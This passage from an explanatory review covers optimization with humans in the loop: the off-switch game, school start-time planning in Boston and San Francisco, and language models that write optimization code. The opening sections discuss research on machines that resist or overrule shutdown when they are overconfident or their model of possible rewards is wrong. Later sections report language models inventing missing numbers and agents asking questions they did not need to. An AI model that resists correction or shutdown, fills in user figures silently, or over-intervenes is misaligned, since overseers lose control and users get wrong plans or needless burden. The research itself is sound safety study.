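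| 0.9 | 7.5 | 9 | 14% |
| 0.99 | 9.75 | 9.9 | 1.5% |
| 0.999 | 9.975 | 9.99 | 0.15% |

At 99% confidence, even perfect oversight adds only 0.15, and almost every manager is wrong at least 1.5% of the time. A completely certain machine will wait only if it believes the person never makes mistakes.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard this as partly desirable. They point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. If a machine's confidence is justified and the person often errs, the person is better off when the machine overrules them.

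In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. They advise designers to represent that uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident machine is hard to correct, but making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants leads to worse decisions.

Later work has extended the game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows that, for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, the machine's choice depends on just five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the person is not fully rational, the machine must be uncertain for it to leave the switch alone. This result doesn't imply that uncertainty is enough.

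This approach can fall short when the machine is uncertain about the wrong things. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes scenarios in which errors in the machine's model of the possible rewards remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. For example, suppose the objectives a delivery planner considers possible cover only time and cost, and it finds a quick, cheap route past a school at closing time. The plan is worth +10 under all of these objectives, so the planner treats any rejection as a mistake. If the manager's error rate is 10%, the planner calculates that waiting for approval is worth 9 and acting without it is worth 10. If the plan actually has a 30% chance of being worth −15 and a 70% chance of being worth +10, waiting is worth 5.85 and acting is worth 2.5.

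*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the same failure with a machine that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. Because the machine is uncertain only about the colour, it has a reason to ask people which colour they prefer, but their answers would not stop it from making paperclips.

Another objection applies even if the model is right. *Problem of Fully Updated Deference*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a machine which expects to learn from people can do better than obey them by avoiding shutdown, learning what it can by watching them, and then acting on its own. In the example above, a machine that could find out for itself whether the plan is good would get 7, compared with 5.85 from waiting for a person who errs 10% of the time. Once it has learned all it can, it averages over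 any remaining uncertainty and behaves as if it had a fixed objective. A machine that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown from the start.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept part of this criticism. In their game, the person's decision is the machine's only source of information, which they call an important limitation. They say that a machine with other sources might disable the switch, learn more and then decide.

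According to the essay, such a machine does no harm if it ends up with the true objective, as a defender could argue, but as of 2017 nobody had proposed a formal starting point from which a machine would reliably reach it. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether designers can write down a set of possible objectives that includes the true one. It seems unwise to count on this, because modellers easily leave out features even for a staff roster.

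Carey recommends systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works correctly. For a scheduler, that module could be a few lines of code that block any plan a manager hasn't approved, however confident the solver is.

Such a rule can lower expected value. Suppose a solver is 99% confident in a plan and the manager's error rate is 10%. If the confidence is justified, compulsory approval lowers the expected value from 9.75 to 8.90. If the true probability that the plan is good is only 0.7, approval raises the expected value from 2.5 to 5.85. The rule therefore raises expected value overall if the chance that the solver is overconfident in this way is above about one in five. If a bad plan could be much worse than −15, a far smaller chance would be enough.

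## How people steer a solver in practice

In interactive optimization, people look at a solution, change the weights or constraints, lock the parts they like and ask for another. This gives them more say in what the solver proposes next than only approving or rejecting a plan would. The person decides what to try, whereas in most of the methods covered so far the solver decides what to ask. *LAPPI* (2025) describes interactive optimization as an approach for problems where users can't specify their preferences in advance.

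### Helping the search or changing the objective

People step in because they see a better solution than the solver has found or disagree with what it is optimizing. Suppose the solver scores the three rosters from earlier with a weight of 0.5 on savings, so A is worth 6.5, B 6 and C 5. If a quick search has found only B and the manager suggests A, the suggestion improves the search without changing the objective. If the solver has proved that A is optimal and the manager still switches to B, then the manager's weight on savings is at most 0.4, the model is missing something, or the manager has made a mistake.

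A solver can score each manual change under the current objective. It should keep changes that raise the score and, when a change lowers it, ask why the person prefers the new version.

A person can sometimes direct a solver's search and hint at which trade-offs they like with a single choice. *Introducing Interactions in Multi-Objective Optimization of Software Architectures* (2023) describes a study in which 14 participants, mainly academics, explored designs for a software system this way. At each step, they could pick one of four representative designs and ask the tool to search for others reachable from it. Three such choices give 64 paths, with 41,821 designs in all.

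Running a solver with and without a constraint shows how much the constraint worsens the best solution. Boston's school district used to expect students of any age to walk up to half a mile to a bus stop. According to K-12 Dive, an algorithm showed that a shorter limit for younger students would cost very little, so the district changed its policy. Most students now walk no more than a fifth of a mile.

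### Boston's school start times

The same district had much less success with start times. Each bus serves several schools in turn, so the district staggers their start times, and changing one school's time can disrupt the routes of others. In 2017, an MIT team that had won the district's bus-routing competition built a model to choose a start time for every school.

The district wanted fewer elementary students to finish after 4 p.m. and more high school students to start after 8 a.m., because teenagers sleep less when school starts early. It also wanted lower costs, suitable times for students with special needs, and a fairer spread of the popular times. Ellen Goodman, a law professor, writes in The Regulatory Review that officials had considered another goal, "minimizing overall change in the system", but gave priority to the others.

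| Measure | Existing schedule | Proposed schedule |
|---|---|---|
| High school students starting before 8 a.m. | 74% | 6% |
| Elementary students dismissed after 4 p.m. | 33% | 15% |
| White students starting between 8 and 9 a.m. | 39% | about 54%, as in the other major racial groups |
| Annual saving | none | $12 million |

The savings and the figures for early starts and late dismissals come from *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* (Bertsimas, Delarue and colleagues, 2020), which the designers wrote with district staff. The paper also reports that 85% of schools would have had a new start time, with a median change of one hour. At 17 elementary schools, the change would have been two hours or more, according to *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017). Some children's start time would have moved from 9:30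 to 7:15.

The School Committee approved the new policy on December 6, 2017, and the district announced the times the next day. About 200 opponents came to a committee meeting, and nearly 9,000 people signed a petition. Roughly two weeks after the vote, the district shelved the plan. It kept the team's bus routes, which had already cut the fleet by 7%.

Opponents argued that the district had consulted people about the wrong things. In Bay State Banner's *BPS start time process showed little respect for parents, students*, the Boston Education Justice Alliance accepted that most parents at the meetings wanted high schools to start later, but said nobody had asked them about starting elementary schools earlier. Citizens for Public Schools (2018) complained that the district never revealed the actual changes during 18 months of consultation. The group also cited a youth program's survey of about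 three dozen students, all of whom opposed the change. A later finish could stop teenagers from collecting younger siblings or getting to their jobs.

The district's survey supports part of this complaint. In Boston Public Schools' *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), 6,365 parents and 2,102 staff rated possible start times from 1 to 7. Times between 8:00 and 8:30 were the most popular. But a family's rating of 7:30 doesn't show how they would feel about moving there from 9:30, and objections to that kind of change defeated the plan.

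People also disputed whether the plan was fair. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, pointed out that parents of color are more likely to have low-wage jobs with inflexible hours, and less able to pay for care when school ends before 2 p.m. The NAACP and the Lawyers' Committee said in their *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools' Re-evaluation of Bell Times* that an equity assessment must look at more than an equal spread of start times. By the opponents' count, the plan gave two thirds of Black and Latino elementary students very difficult schedules. This is compatible with the 54% in the table, which covers students of all ages.

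Joi Ito gives the designers' side in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*. Ito, then at MIT, had co-signed an op-ed criticizing the district before he met the designers. They showed him a photograph of the protesters, who were nearly all white, although white families make up only about 15% of the school population. The old schedule had mostly disadvantaged poorer families. The designers knew that some families in every school would be unhappy, but they had not expected such a strong reaction. Ito notes that they could have added constraints to rule out extreme cases, such as schools finishing at 1:30. Arthur Delarue, one of the designers, told MuckRock that the work was meant to show districts what any set of start times would cost.

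The photograph is reasonable evidence that the protesters didn't represent all families, but it isn't evidence against the NAACP's objection, which was about the families the plan was supposed to help. Goodman argues in *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (The Regulatory Review, 2019) that people might have preferred more stability if they could have tried the model themselves, though that would have meant less equity. She also concedes that too many families might have rejected the changes no matter how well officials explained them.

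Disruption would have been easy to include, since the district knew every school's current start time. Michelle Wu, then the City Council president, wanted no school to move by more than an hour in a year. Running the model with that limit would have shown how much of the $12 million and the other gains the district would have to give up to meet it.

### San Francisco's second attempt

Delarue and Sébastien Martin, another of the Boston designers, later worked with Zhen Lian on start times for San Francisco's 133 public schools. A new California law required high schools to start no earlier than 8:30 and middle schools no earlier than 8:00. The district contacted Delarue in December 2020 and had a new schedule by April 2021.

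According to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now works, the researchers replaced the detailed bus model with a rough approximation of transport costs. The solver could then produce a schedule in tens of seconds, compared with 30 minutes in Boston. They narrowed the possibilities to a few thousand schedules that wouldn't raise bus costs too much, then built a spreadsheet in which officials could tick constraints and see the best remaining options. A two-hour meeting has time for only four 30-minute runs, but with 30-second runs officials could test almost any idea that came up.

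The district chose three start times: 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30. The schedule saves nearly $5.5 million a year and gives many neighbouring elementary schools matching afternoon finish times, so that teachers can use the time after school for professional development. In *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, Delarue, Lian and Martin also model how researchers and policymakers work together. They conclude that reducing how much each group depends on the other matters more than making either more productive. They therefore recommend investing in interactive tools ahead of faster algorithms, although their own tool was only practical because the solver was fast.

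INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) calls the new schedule "broadly supported" and cites a survey of nearly 28,000 elementary school families and staff. Patel's *Surprise?* (2023), a student poster on the survey, reports 6,304 responses, so 28,000 may be the number of people who received the survey. Average satisfaction was 3.26 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral.

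| Parents who got | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Their first choice of start time | 4.09 |
| Their second choice | 2.73 |
| Their third choice | 1.84 |

This is mild support. African American families averaged 2.98 and Asian families 3.41. Adjusting for differences in who responded changed the overall average by at most 0.04.

San Francisco also had advantages that Boston lacked. The law forced it to act, and its schools were teaching online, so families were not in the middle of a normal routine. The comparison therefore can't show how much the tool contributed. Accounts also differ on who used it. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) includes parents and principals among the users, while UVA Darden and INFORMS describe a tool for policymakers and district leaders. If only officials used it, San Francisco provides little evidence of what happens when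 families can explore the options themselves.

### Denver's buses and San Francisco's coins

Denver's school district used a similar tool to handle schools' requests for new start times. Amanda Chu, a doctoral student at Georgia Tech, designed it to cut the distance buses drive between the end of one route and the start of the next. Users can define costs and rank their importance. The head of transportation told K-12 Dive that she could now approve some requests but had to refuse others. By Chu's figures, the tool led to 34 fewer routes and 12% fewer buses in the 2018–19 school year. These figures don't show whether the ranked costs matched what the schools wanted.

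Asking the public for weights directly can go badly. In 2024, San Francisco's school district surveyed parents about the criteria for closing schools. Mission Local reports that parents had to divide 12 imaginary coins among baskets, one marked "equity". Parents for Public Schools of San Francisco complained in its *Data Talk* that the district had focused on putting numbers into a formula and had seemingly discarded more useful conversations from dozens of town halls.

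The coins have the same problem with units as the roster scores. A parent who puts six coins on equity hasn't said how much extra travel they would accept for a given gain in equity, so the same coins could lead to different closures. Showing parents two complete closure plans, with the schools named, would have given them something definite to compare.

### What simulated users leave out

Many of the question-asking methods in earlier sections were tested on simulated users whose utility functions stay the same throughout. Real people discover requirements when they see a solution. In *I Want It That Way* (Lawless, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2024), for example, a person realizes they want a break only after seeing two hours of back-to-back meetings. A solver that works with people should therefore show them complete, realistic solutions early on, even if a more abstract question would be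 more informative according to its model. Boston, by contrast, spent 18 months asking about start times in general and published the actual schedule only after the vote.

People may also anchor on the first proposal and judge everything else against it. In the software study, each of the four options at the first step leads to only 16 of the 64 paths, so someone who never goes back misses the other 48. A simulated user with fixed weights would not anchor on the first proposal. To check for anchoring, a solver could randomly assign people to start from roster A or roster C. If the two groups ended up with clearly different weights, the starting point would have influenced their answers.

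Simulated users also never get tired, and each one in the car-rental experiment was asked up to 160 questions. In San Francisco, a single survey had a response rate below 10% at some schools and almost 50% at others. Satisfaction was slightly lower at schools where more people responded, which may mean that unhappy families were more likely to reply. A solver that learns only from the people who answer could give complaints too much weight. Ito suspects that in Boston, too, the families who gained from the plan paid less attention to it.

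### When the people affected disagree

With one decision-maker, each correct answer can narrow the range of possible weights. With several, the solver may learn everyone's weights exactly and still not know which solution to choose. Suppose the manager's weight on savings is 0.8 and a staff representative's is 0.1. The rosters then have these utilities:

| Roster | Manager | Representative | Total | Lower of the two | Larger regret |
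|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.8 | 2.1 | **11.9** | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| B | 7.8 | 3.6 | 11.4 | 3.6 | **2.0** |
| C | 5 | 5 | 10 | **5** | 4.8 |

Adding up the utilities favours A, protecting the less satisfied person favours C, and minimizing the larger regret favours B. The calculations are the same as for one manager with an uncertain weight, but here both weights are correct, so asking more questions about them will not remove the conflict.

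The total depends on the scale of each person's utilities, as the average over possible utility functions did earlier. If we multiply the representative's numbers by three, C has the highest total. We can't find the right multiplier from comparisons between rosters. A representative who knows that the solver adds up utilities also has a reason to exaggerate the stakes.

Pooling everyone's answers as if they came from one person hides the problem. Suppose three parents rank start times as follows:

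- The first prefers 7:30, then 8:30, then 9:30.
- The second prefers 8:30, then 9:30, then 7:30.
- The third prefers 9:30, then 7:30, then 8:30.

Two of the three parents prefer 7:30 to 8:30, two prefer 8:30 to 9:30, and two prefer 9:30 to 7:30. No single utility function fits all their answers. The Bradley-Terry model, which treats disagreement as random error, would give 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30 the same utility. The solver would then treat the choice as unimportant, although every parent cares about it.

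Among 76 parents at one large Boston elementary school, every start time had at least one parent who liked it and one who disliked it. The district's slides quoted a parent who suggested taking parental preferences "largely off the table" for that reason. But even if no schedule can please everyone, some will upset far more people than others, or upset them much more intensely. A solver can take this into account if it keeps each group's utilities separate and reports who gains and who loses under each schedule.

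Some apparent conflicts between goals disappear when the solver finds a better plan. *A community-driven optimization framework for redrawing school attendance boundaries* (2025) reports plans that improve socioeconomic integration, transport efficiency and the continuity of children's moves between schools, goals that people often assume compete. Where a conflict remains, someone has to decide how to weigh one group's losses against another's gains. In Boston, the district compared racial groups by their share of popular start times, while the NAACP wanted it to consider the hardship each schedule would cause. The solver could have produced a schedule for each standard, but choosing between them was a job for officials accountable to families.

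## What goes wrong when a language model writes the objective

In most of the work so far, a person who understands the problem formulates it and leaves only some weights, preferences or goals open. Increasingly, the user describes the problem in ordinary language, and a language model writes the variables, constraints, objective and code. Researchers call this autoformulation. A solver needs a value for every coefficient, so if the user leaves one out, the language model has to ask for it, stop, or make it up.

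### From request to answer

According to Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ORSMT*, an autoformulation system produces written mathematics, a solver program, and a report with the solution, its objective value and the solver's status. A typical system works like this:

1. The language model reads the request and any data, and decides what the variables are.
2. It writes the constraints and the objective.
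3. It turns them into code for a solver.
4. The solver runs the code and returns a status, such as "optimal" or "infeasible", with a solution if it found one.
5. If the code crashes or the problem is infeasible, the language model sees the error message and tries again.

The 2024 system OptiMUS already used this loop, with separate modules for formulation, coding and revision. *Opt-Verifier* (2026) quotes its designers as saying that coding errors are easier to find and fix than formulation errors. This is still true, and *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a survey, reports that sending error messages back to the model addresses only the 21–31% of failures that are pure coding errors.

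### One missing penalty

Suppose a factory manager sends this request: "We have 50 workers on 40 hours a week. Each can make 10 kg of food I or 6 kg of food II an hour. We have orders for 12,000 kg of food I and 6,000 kg of food II. Late food I costs us 0.5 yuan per kg, and there's a penalty for late food II too. What should we make this week?" This example is simplified from *SAILOR* (Sadeghi, Smith and Del Rey Fernández, 2026).

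The orders need 2,200 hours of work and the factory has 2,000, so 200 hours' worth of food will be late. That means 2,000 kg of food I, at a cost of 1,000 yuan, or 1,200 kg of food II, at a cost that depends on the missing penalty. Suppose the true penalty is 0.6 yuan per kg. Here is what happens with different guesses:

| Penalty for food II in the code | Food that is late | Cost the solver reports | True cost | Solver status |
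|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | II | 600 | 720 | Optimal |
| 0.6 (correct) | II | 720 | 720 | Optimal |
| 1 | I | 1,000 | 1,000 | Optimal |
| 2 | I | 1,000 | 1,000 | Optimal |

If the language model writes 1, the factory pays 280 yuan more than it needs to. If it copies the 0.5 from food I, the plan is right but the reported cost is wrong. The last two rows have different penalties but the same plan and the same cost, so even a correct plan with a correct cost doesn't show that the penalty is correct.

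The manager doesn't need to know the exact penalty, only whether it is above or below about 0.83 yuan per kg, where the best plan changes.

### Why the solver cannot detect the mistake

A solution is "optimal" if no other feasible solution is better under the program's objective. The solver receives only the program, so it can't check whether that objective matches the user's request. *SemOPT* (2026) calls it a semantic error when the code runs and returns a value, but for a different problem from the one the user described.

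Such errors occur even when the request is complete. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answers, Costly Models*, ran 6,171 programs written by 11 language models for fully specified tasks. The solver reported "optimal" for 4,602 of them, but 338 of those had the wrong objective value. On harder tasks, a far larger share of the programs that produce a solution can be wrong. The survey cites a test in which 91.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's programs gave a feasible solution but only 0.5% of its formulations were correct.

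A language model can get the form of the objective wrong as well as the numbers. *OptArgus* (2026) lists errors such as maximizing something the user wants to minimize, substituting a different objective, softening a hard constraint, and turning a preference into a hard constraint. Human modellers also turn preferences into hard constraints, as in the earlier example of "no deliveries after six".

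Newer checks examine more than the solver's status, but most of them would miss the invented penalty. ReLoop, which the survey describes, changes a number in a constraint and checks whether the objective value changes too. If it doesn't, a constraint may be missing. In the factory program, changing the working hours changes the cost as it should, so the program would pass this test.

ORSMT compares the written mathematics with the code by searching for a plan that one allows and the other forbids, or for two plans that they rank differently. On 3,034 problems, checking and repair raised the share of outputs in which the mathematics and code matched from 43.2% to 88.2%. The share that also had the correct answer rose only from 25.2% to 40.2%. If the mathematics and the code both used a penalty of 1, they would count as a match. ORSMT can also check the code against requirements in the request,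 but this request contains no figure for food II to check against.

A more promising approach is to look for numbers that have no source. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) lists each number with its role and requires its value to appear in the description. SAILOR also looks for unsupported numbers and then asks the user about them.

### How SAILOR asks for missing numbers

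SAILOR works in five steps:

1. A language model translates the request into solver code and lists the numbers it guessed.
2. A program extracts every number from the code and checks whether it appears in the request.
3. For each unsupported number, SAILOR starts with a range from one hundredth of the guess to 100 times the guess. It tries different values, re-solves the problem, and measures how much the result changes.
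4. It asks the question with the highest score, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty multiplied by a factor between 0.5 and 1 that depends on how much the number matters.
5. It puts the answer into the code, re-solves, and repeats, for up to 30 questions.

Matching numbers by value is imperfect. If the language model gave food II a penalty of 0.5 and didn't list it as a guess, SAILOR could treat it as stated in the request, where 0.5 is the penalty for food I. If the model left out the penalty for food II, SAILOR would have no number to ask about.

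Sadeghi and colleagues tested SAILOR on 1,723 problems from seven benchmarks. They replaced important numbers with phrases such as "a certain rate", and a simulated user supplied the true values when asked. An answer counted as a match if its objective value was within 0.01% of the reference.

| Dataset | Match without questions | Match with questions | Questions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL4LP | 16.3% | 87.6% | 1.4 |
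| EasyLP | 34.2% | 79.8% | 1.5 |
| NL4OPT | 13.2% | 78.1% | 1.4 |
| ReSocratic | 13.1% | 77.9% | 1.8 |
| IndustryOR | 15.0% | 64.3% | 2.4 |
| ComplexOR | 5.6% | 50.0% | 1.9 |
| ComplexLP | 5.7% | 27.0% | 5.7 |

The first column of results shows that guesses are rarely good enough, even from a capable model (GPT-5.3-Codex). The improvement is large, but it was measured with an unusually helpful simulated user, who revealed the exact value even when SAILOR asked only whether a number was above some threshold. A real manager might say "a bit more than for food I", and Sadeghi and colleagues leave such approximate answers to future work. The full system could also revise its remaining guesses after each answer, so the questions may not account for all of the improvement.

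The quality of the translation mattered most. Replacing GPT-5.3-Codex with the much weaker GPT-4o-mini cut the match rate by 27.8 to 54.8 percentage points on the three datasets for which Sadeghi and colleagues report figures. The largest drop was on IndustryOR, from 64.3% to 9.5%. Asking for a missing number can't fix an optimization model that has the wrong constraints. Even when the description included every number, the match rate on ComplexLP was only 46.0%.

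Ranking the questions by their effect on the solution made almost no difference. The average match rate across datasets was 66.4% with the ranking and 66.1% without it, and on three of the seven datasets the rate was higher without it. The released code now turns the ranking off by default. The test should have favoured the ranking, because Sadeghi and colleagues chose which numbers to hide using much the same measures of importance, a circularity they point out.

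One likely reason is that SAILOR asked few questions and rarely came near its limit of 30. If it was going to ask about nearly every missing number, the order hardly mattered. A ranking might matter more for a user who will answer only one or two questions, but SAILOR's measure would not be ideal for this because it is based largely on how far the optimal value moves, not on whether a different plan becomes best. For example, raising the penalty for food II from 0.1 to 0.8 increases the factory's cost from 120 to 960 yuan without changing the plan, so a question that only distinguishes between those two penalties has no value by the earlier definition.

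### Translating preferences into weighted clauses

*Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (Orvalho, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that include preferences. In weighted partial maximum satisfiability, or MaxSAT, some logical conditions are hard and the rest are soft, each with a weight. The solver satisfies all the hard conditions and minimizes the total weight of the soft ones it violates. A language model reads the request and writes a program that sets up these conditions and calls the solver.

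The test has 25 problems in each of three families: choosing the largest set of points in a network so that no two are directly connected, scheduling, and covering a list of elements with sets of the lowest total weight. Each problem has one version without preferences and three with different preferences. An answer counts only if it is feasible and optimal under a reference model hidden from the language model.

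Without a solver, the language models almost always failed. When asked for a schedule directly, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro never gave an optimal one. When they first planned the encoding and then wrote the MaxSAT program, they succeeded on 56% and 59% of scheduling problems. Most of the remaining failures involved preferences:

| Problem | Model | No preferences | First set | Second set | Third set |
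|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconnected points | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 44% | 40% | 40% |
| Unconnected points | GPT-5.5 | 96% | 72% | 28% | 8% |
| Scheduling | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 56% | 48% | 36% |
| Scheduling | GPT-5.5 | 92% | 92% | 20% | 20% |
| Set cover | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 88% | 80% | 80% |
| Set cover | GPT-5.5 | 100% | 88% | 72% | 68% |

These models could usually encode the hard constraints but often made mistakes encoding preferences, even though the description stated them, including any weights and priorities. Orvalho and colleagues acknowledge that the solver guarantees optimality only for the preferences in the program, and they leave clarification of vague requests to future work.

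Sometimes the weights on missed deadlines don't affect which schedule is best. In one example, six jobs share a machine and each has a preferred deadline. One schedule misses only a single deadline, which no schedule could meet because two other jobs have to run first. That schedule is "necessarily optimal", meaning it is optimal whatever the weights are. But suppose every schedule must miss either one "high-priority" deadline or two "medium-priority" ones. With weights of 3 and 2, the best schedule misses the high-priority deadline, and with weights of 5 and 2, it misses the two medium-priority ones. The words "high" and "medium" don't determine which weights are right, so a language model that picks the numbers is making the decision for the user.

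### Learning from the solver

PEARL, by Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), trains a language model to work with a solver for up to eight turns, during which the model can write code, run it, read the output and revise. The reward is 1 if the final objective value matches the reference, plus up to 0.3 for using the right format.

The trained model has only 4 billion parameters but averaged 69.7% over eight benchmarks, close to GPT-5's 71.4%. Before training, it scored 22.2% when it wrote the code in one go and 36.3% with the solver available, so most of the gain came from learning how to use the feedback.

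| Benchmark | PEARL | GPT-5, one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| NL4Opt | 85.3% | 83.8% |
| MAMO EasyLP | 91.7% | 94.3% |
| MAMO ComplexLP | 76.1% | 59.2% |
| NLP4LP | 93.3% | 94.8% |
| OptMATH | 16.9% | 31.3% |
| IndustryOR | 67.9% | 73.0% |
| ComplexOR | 41.7% | 53.7% |
| ReSocratic | 85.0% | 81.1% |

Training mainly removed crashes and formatting errors, so wrong objective values made up a larger share of the remaining failures. Solver messages give little information about what caused these errors.

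Lu and colleagues state that PEARL has no step for asking a person about missing requirements. The factory program with a penalty of 1 would run without errors, so the solver's output would not prompt PEARL to revise it. They also warn that a model with missing or extra constraints can reach the reference value by chance and earn the full reward, but they don't measure how often this happens.

### What a high benchmark score measures

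The best models now score well on fully specified problems, though unevenly. On Li and colleagues' 561 tasks, published in September 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91.3% right, GPT-5.5 79.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 78.8%. The weakest of the 11 models got 37.1%. Average accuracy across all the models was 93.9% on problems that split into independent parts, but 27.3% on five problems that require adding variables during the search.

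Simple methods also help. In *Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) let 11 small and medium-sized Qwen models revise their programs after running them. On 2,634 problems from nine benchmarks, this raised every model's average accuracy, by up to 49 percentage points, without any training. Newer and larger models will probably score higher still.

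Some benchmarks make the numbers harder to find. In *NLData2Opt* (2026), the model has to derive or predict them from data. The best score on any type of task was 0.77 out of 1, although the models tested were fairly old. This still differs from inferring an unstated preference, because the data contain the answer.

In these benchmarks, every problem has one correct objective value, which the description and data are supposed to determine. Curators remove problems for which this isn't true. *Beyond Verified Answers* (2026) uses a corrected version of MAMO ComplexLP in which earlier researchers revised or removed invalid and ambiguous problems, reducing the set from 211 to 203. This filtering makes sense for testing translation, but it also removes the cases in which a model should notice that something is missing. Ge, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Optimize*, likewise say that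 most evaluations assume a sufficient description. Their example is a courier whose route may or may not have to end where it began. The missing information is a rule, so checking the numbers would not reveal it.

Better modelling alone can't fill such gaps. Suppose two factories send the request about food I and food II, word for word, but delivering food II late costs one factory 0.6 yuan per kg and the other 1 yuan. The first should deliver food II late, and the second should deliver food I late. A language model that sees only the request can't tell the factories apart. If it recommends a single plan without asking about the cost, it will give at least one factory the wrong plan, even if it has a perfect benchmark score.

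Much of the difficulty in real projects lies in working out the problem. *OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 recent models on 31 tasks from paid industrial projects, giving them the original client materials and letting them question a simulated client. The best model, Grok 4.6, produced feasible solutions 88% of the time. The models' feasible solutions were on average about as good as the experts'. Coding and delivery mistakes were the largest category of error for only two of the 11 models. For Grok 4.6, 69% of the errors concerned either the objective and preferences or what is uncertain and when it becomes known.

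## Whether language-model agents know when to ask

People often leave details out of their requests. Lawless and colleagues had 64 employees of a technology company write down, for a week, how they would ask a chatbot to schedule each of their meetings. Of the 114 requests, 57% left out the duration, 28% the time frame and 4% the attendees.

MeetMate, a scheduling assistant built in 2023, had users enter three details in a form, so it didn't have to decide whether to ask about them. Users typed any other preferences into a chat. A language model then checked whether it had enough information to turn each preference into code. If someone wanted to meet before leaving for vacation, for example, MeetMate could ask when they were leaving. In tests, GPT-3 and GPT-4 made this check correctly about 80% of the time. MeetMate didn't ask how important a preference was. In one example, it gave a preference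 top priority because the user wrote "need", and fourth priority when the user wrote "if possible".

An agent doesn't always need to ask about a missing detail, though. In the factory example from the previous section, the best plan changes when the penalty for late food II passes about 0.83 yuan per kg. If the manager has said only that the penalty is at least 1 yuan, the agent can go ahead, because it is cheaper to deliver food I late whatever the exact figure. If the penalty could be anything from 0.5 to 1.5 yuan, the agent should ask. If the manager insists on delivering everything on time, no plan is feasible whatever the penalties are, so the agent has to propose a change, such as 200 hours of overtime.

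### A test of acting, asking and relaxing

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, built a benchmark around these three cases. The agent should:

- act if at least one solution is acceptable under every admissible preference or objective
- ask if each possibility has an acceptable solution but no solution is acceptable under all of them
- relax a constraint if the request is infeasible, by proposing the cheapest permitted change and a solution that works after it.

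If only optimal solutions are acceptable, the condition for acting is that some solution is necessarily optimal.

In one example, four residents rank four apartments. Their rule is to choose the apartment whose worst rank is best.

| Apartment | Ranks given by residents 1 to 4 | Worst rank | Sum of ranks | Rent | Commute (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 3, 1, 3 | **3** | 10 | 9,500 | 36 |
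| 2 | 4, 2, 3, 1 | 4 | 10 | 10,000 | 39 |
| 3 | 2, 4, 2, 4 | 4 | 12 | 10,000 | 18 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 4, 2 | 4 | **8** | 7,000 | 52 |

Li and colleagues turn this into three pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should act in one task but not the other.

| What varies | The agent should act | The agent should ask or relax |
|---|---|---|
| A preference | Resident 1 hasn't compared apartments 1 and 3. Apartment 1 is best either way. | Resident 1 hasn't compared apartments 1 and 2. Whichever they prefer is best, so ask. |
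| The objective | The rule is either the lowest sum of ranks or the most first places. Apartment 4 wins under both. | The rule could also be the best worst rank, under which apartment 1 wins, so ask. |
| The constraints | Rent is at most 10,000 and the commute at most 18 minutes. Only apartment 3 qualifies. | Rent is at most 7,000 and the commute at most 18 minutes. Nothing qualifies, so propose a higher rent or a longer commute. |

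An agent that asks whenever something is missing gets only one task right in each of the first two pairs.

The full benchmark has 4,320 prompts, half of which call for acting. Besides apartments, the prompts cover meeting times, dividing objects among people, and stable matching (pairing members of two groups so that no two people would both prefer each other to their assigned partners). Exact solvers determined the right decision for every prompt.

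GPT-6 Astra chose correctly in 92.57% of cases and on both members of 85.56% of pairs. It made 303 of its 321 errors on tasks where it should simply have acted, so it was wrong on 14% of those tasks and on less than 1% of the others. Claude Sonnet 5 had the same weakness, making 468 of its 551 errors on tasks that called for acting. Astra's pair score adds little, because it is almost exactly what independent errors on the two members of a pair would produce.

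The benchmark does not account for the burden of asking. An agent must ask whenever no solution is best in every case, even if choosing wrongly would hardly matter. Some of those questions would not be worth a person's time under the earlier definition of the value of a question, so an agent with a perfect score could still ask too much in practice.

### How the instructions change the decision

Li and colleagues then built 540 new pairs whose members are alike in certain respects. In a pair about the objective, for instance, both members list the same objectives, and each objective has the same number of acceptable solutions in both. Astra got both members right in 76.67% of these pairs with the original instructions, and in 98.33% when the prompt also stated what each kind of answer must contain.

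The effect was smaller on tasks from the main benchmark. On those tasks, Li and colleagues also tried asking for evidence, such as a solution that works under each possible preference. The table gives the share of pairs with both decisions correct.

| Model | Original prompt | Answer requirements spelled out | Requirements and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 85.74% | 89.17% | 95.19% |
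| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.07% | 81.67% | 88.70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.35% | 91.57% | 93.98% |

Asking the models for evidence probably helps because a model that writes down the best solution for each possibility can check whether those solutions are the same. Reminding the models that they could ask or relax made little difference. Giving them four complete answers to choose from helped Astra and Gemini, but Claude's pair score fell from 81.67% to 67.04% and its unnecessary interventions nearly doubled.

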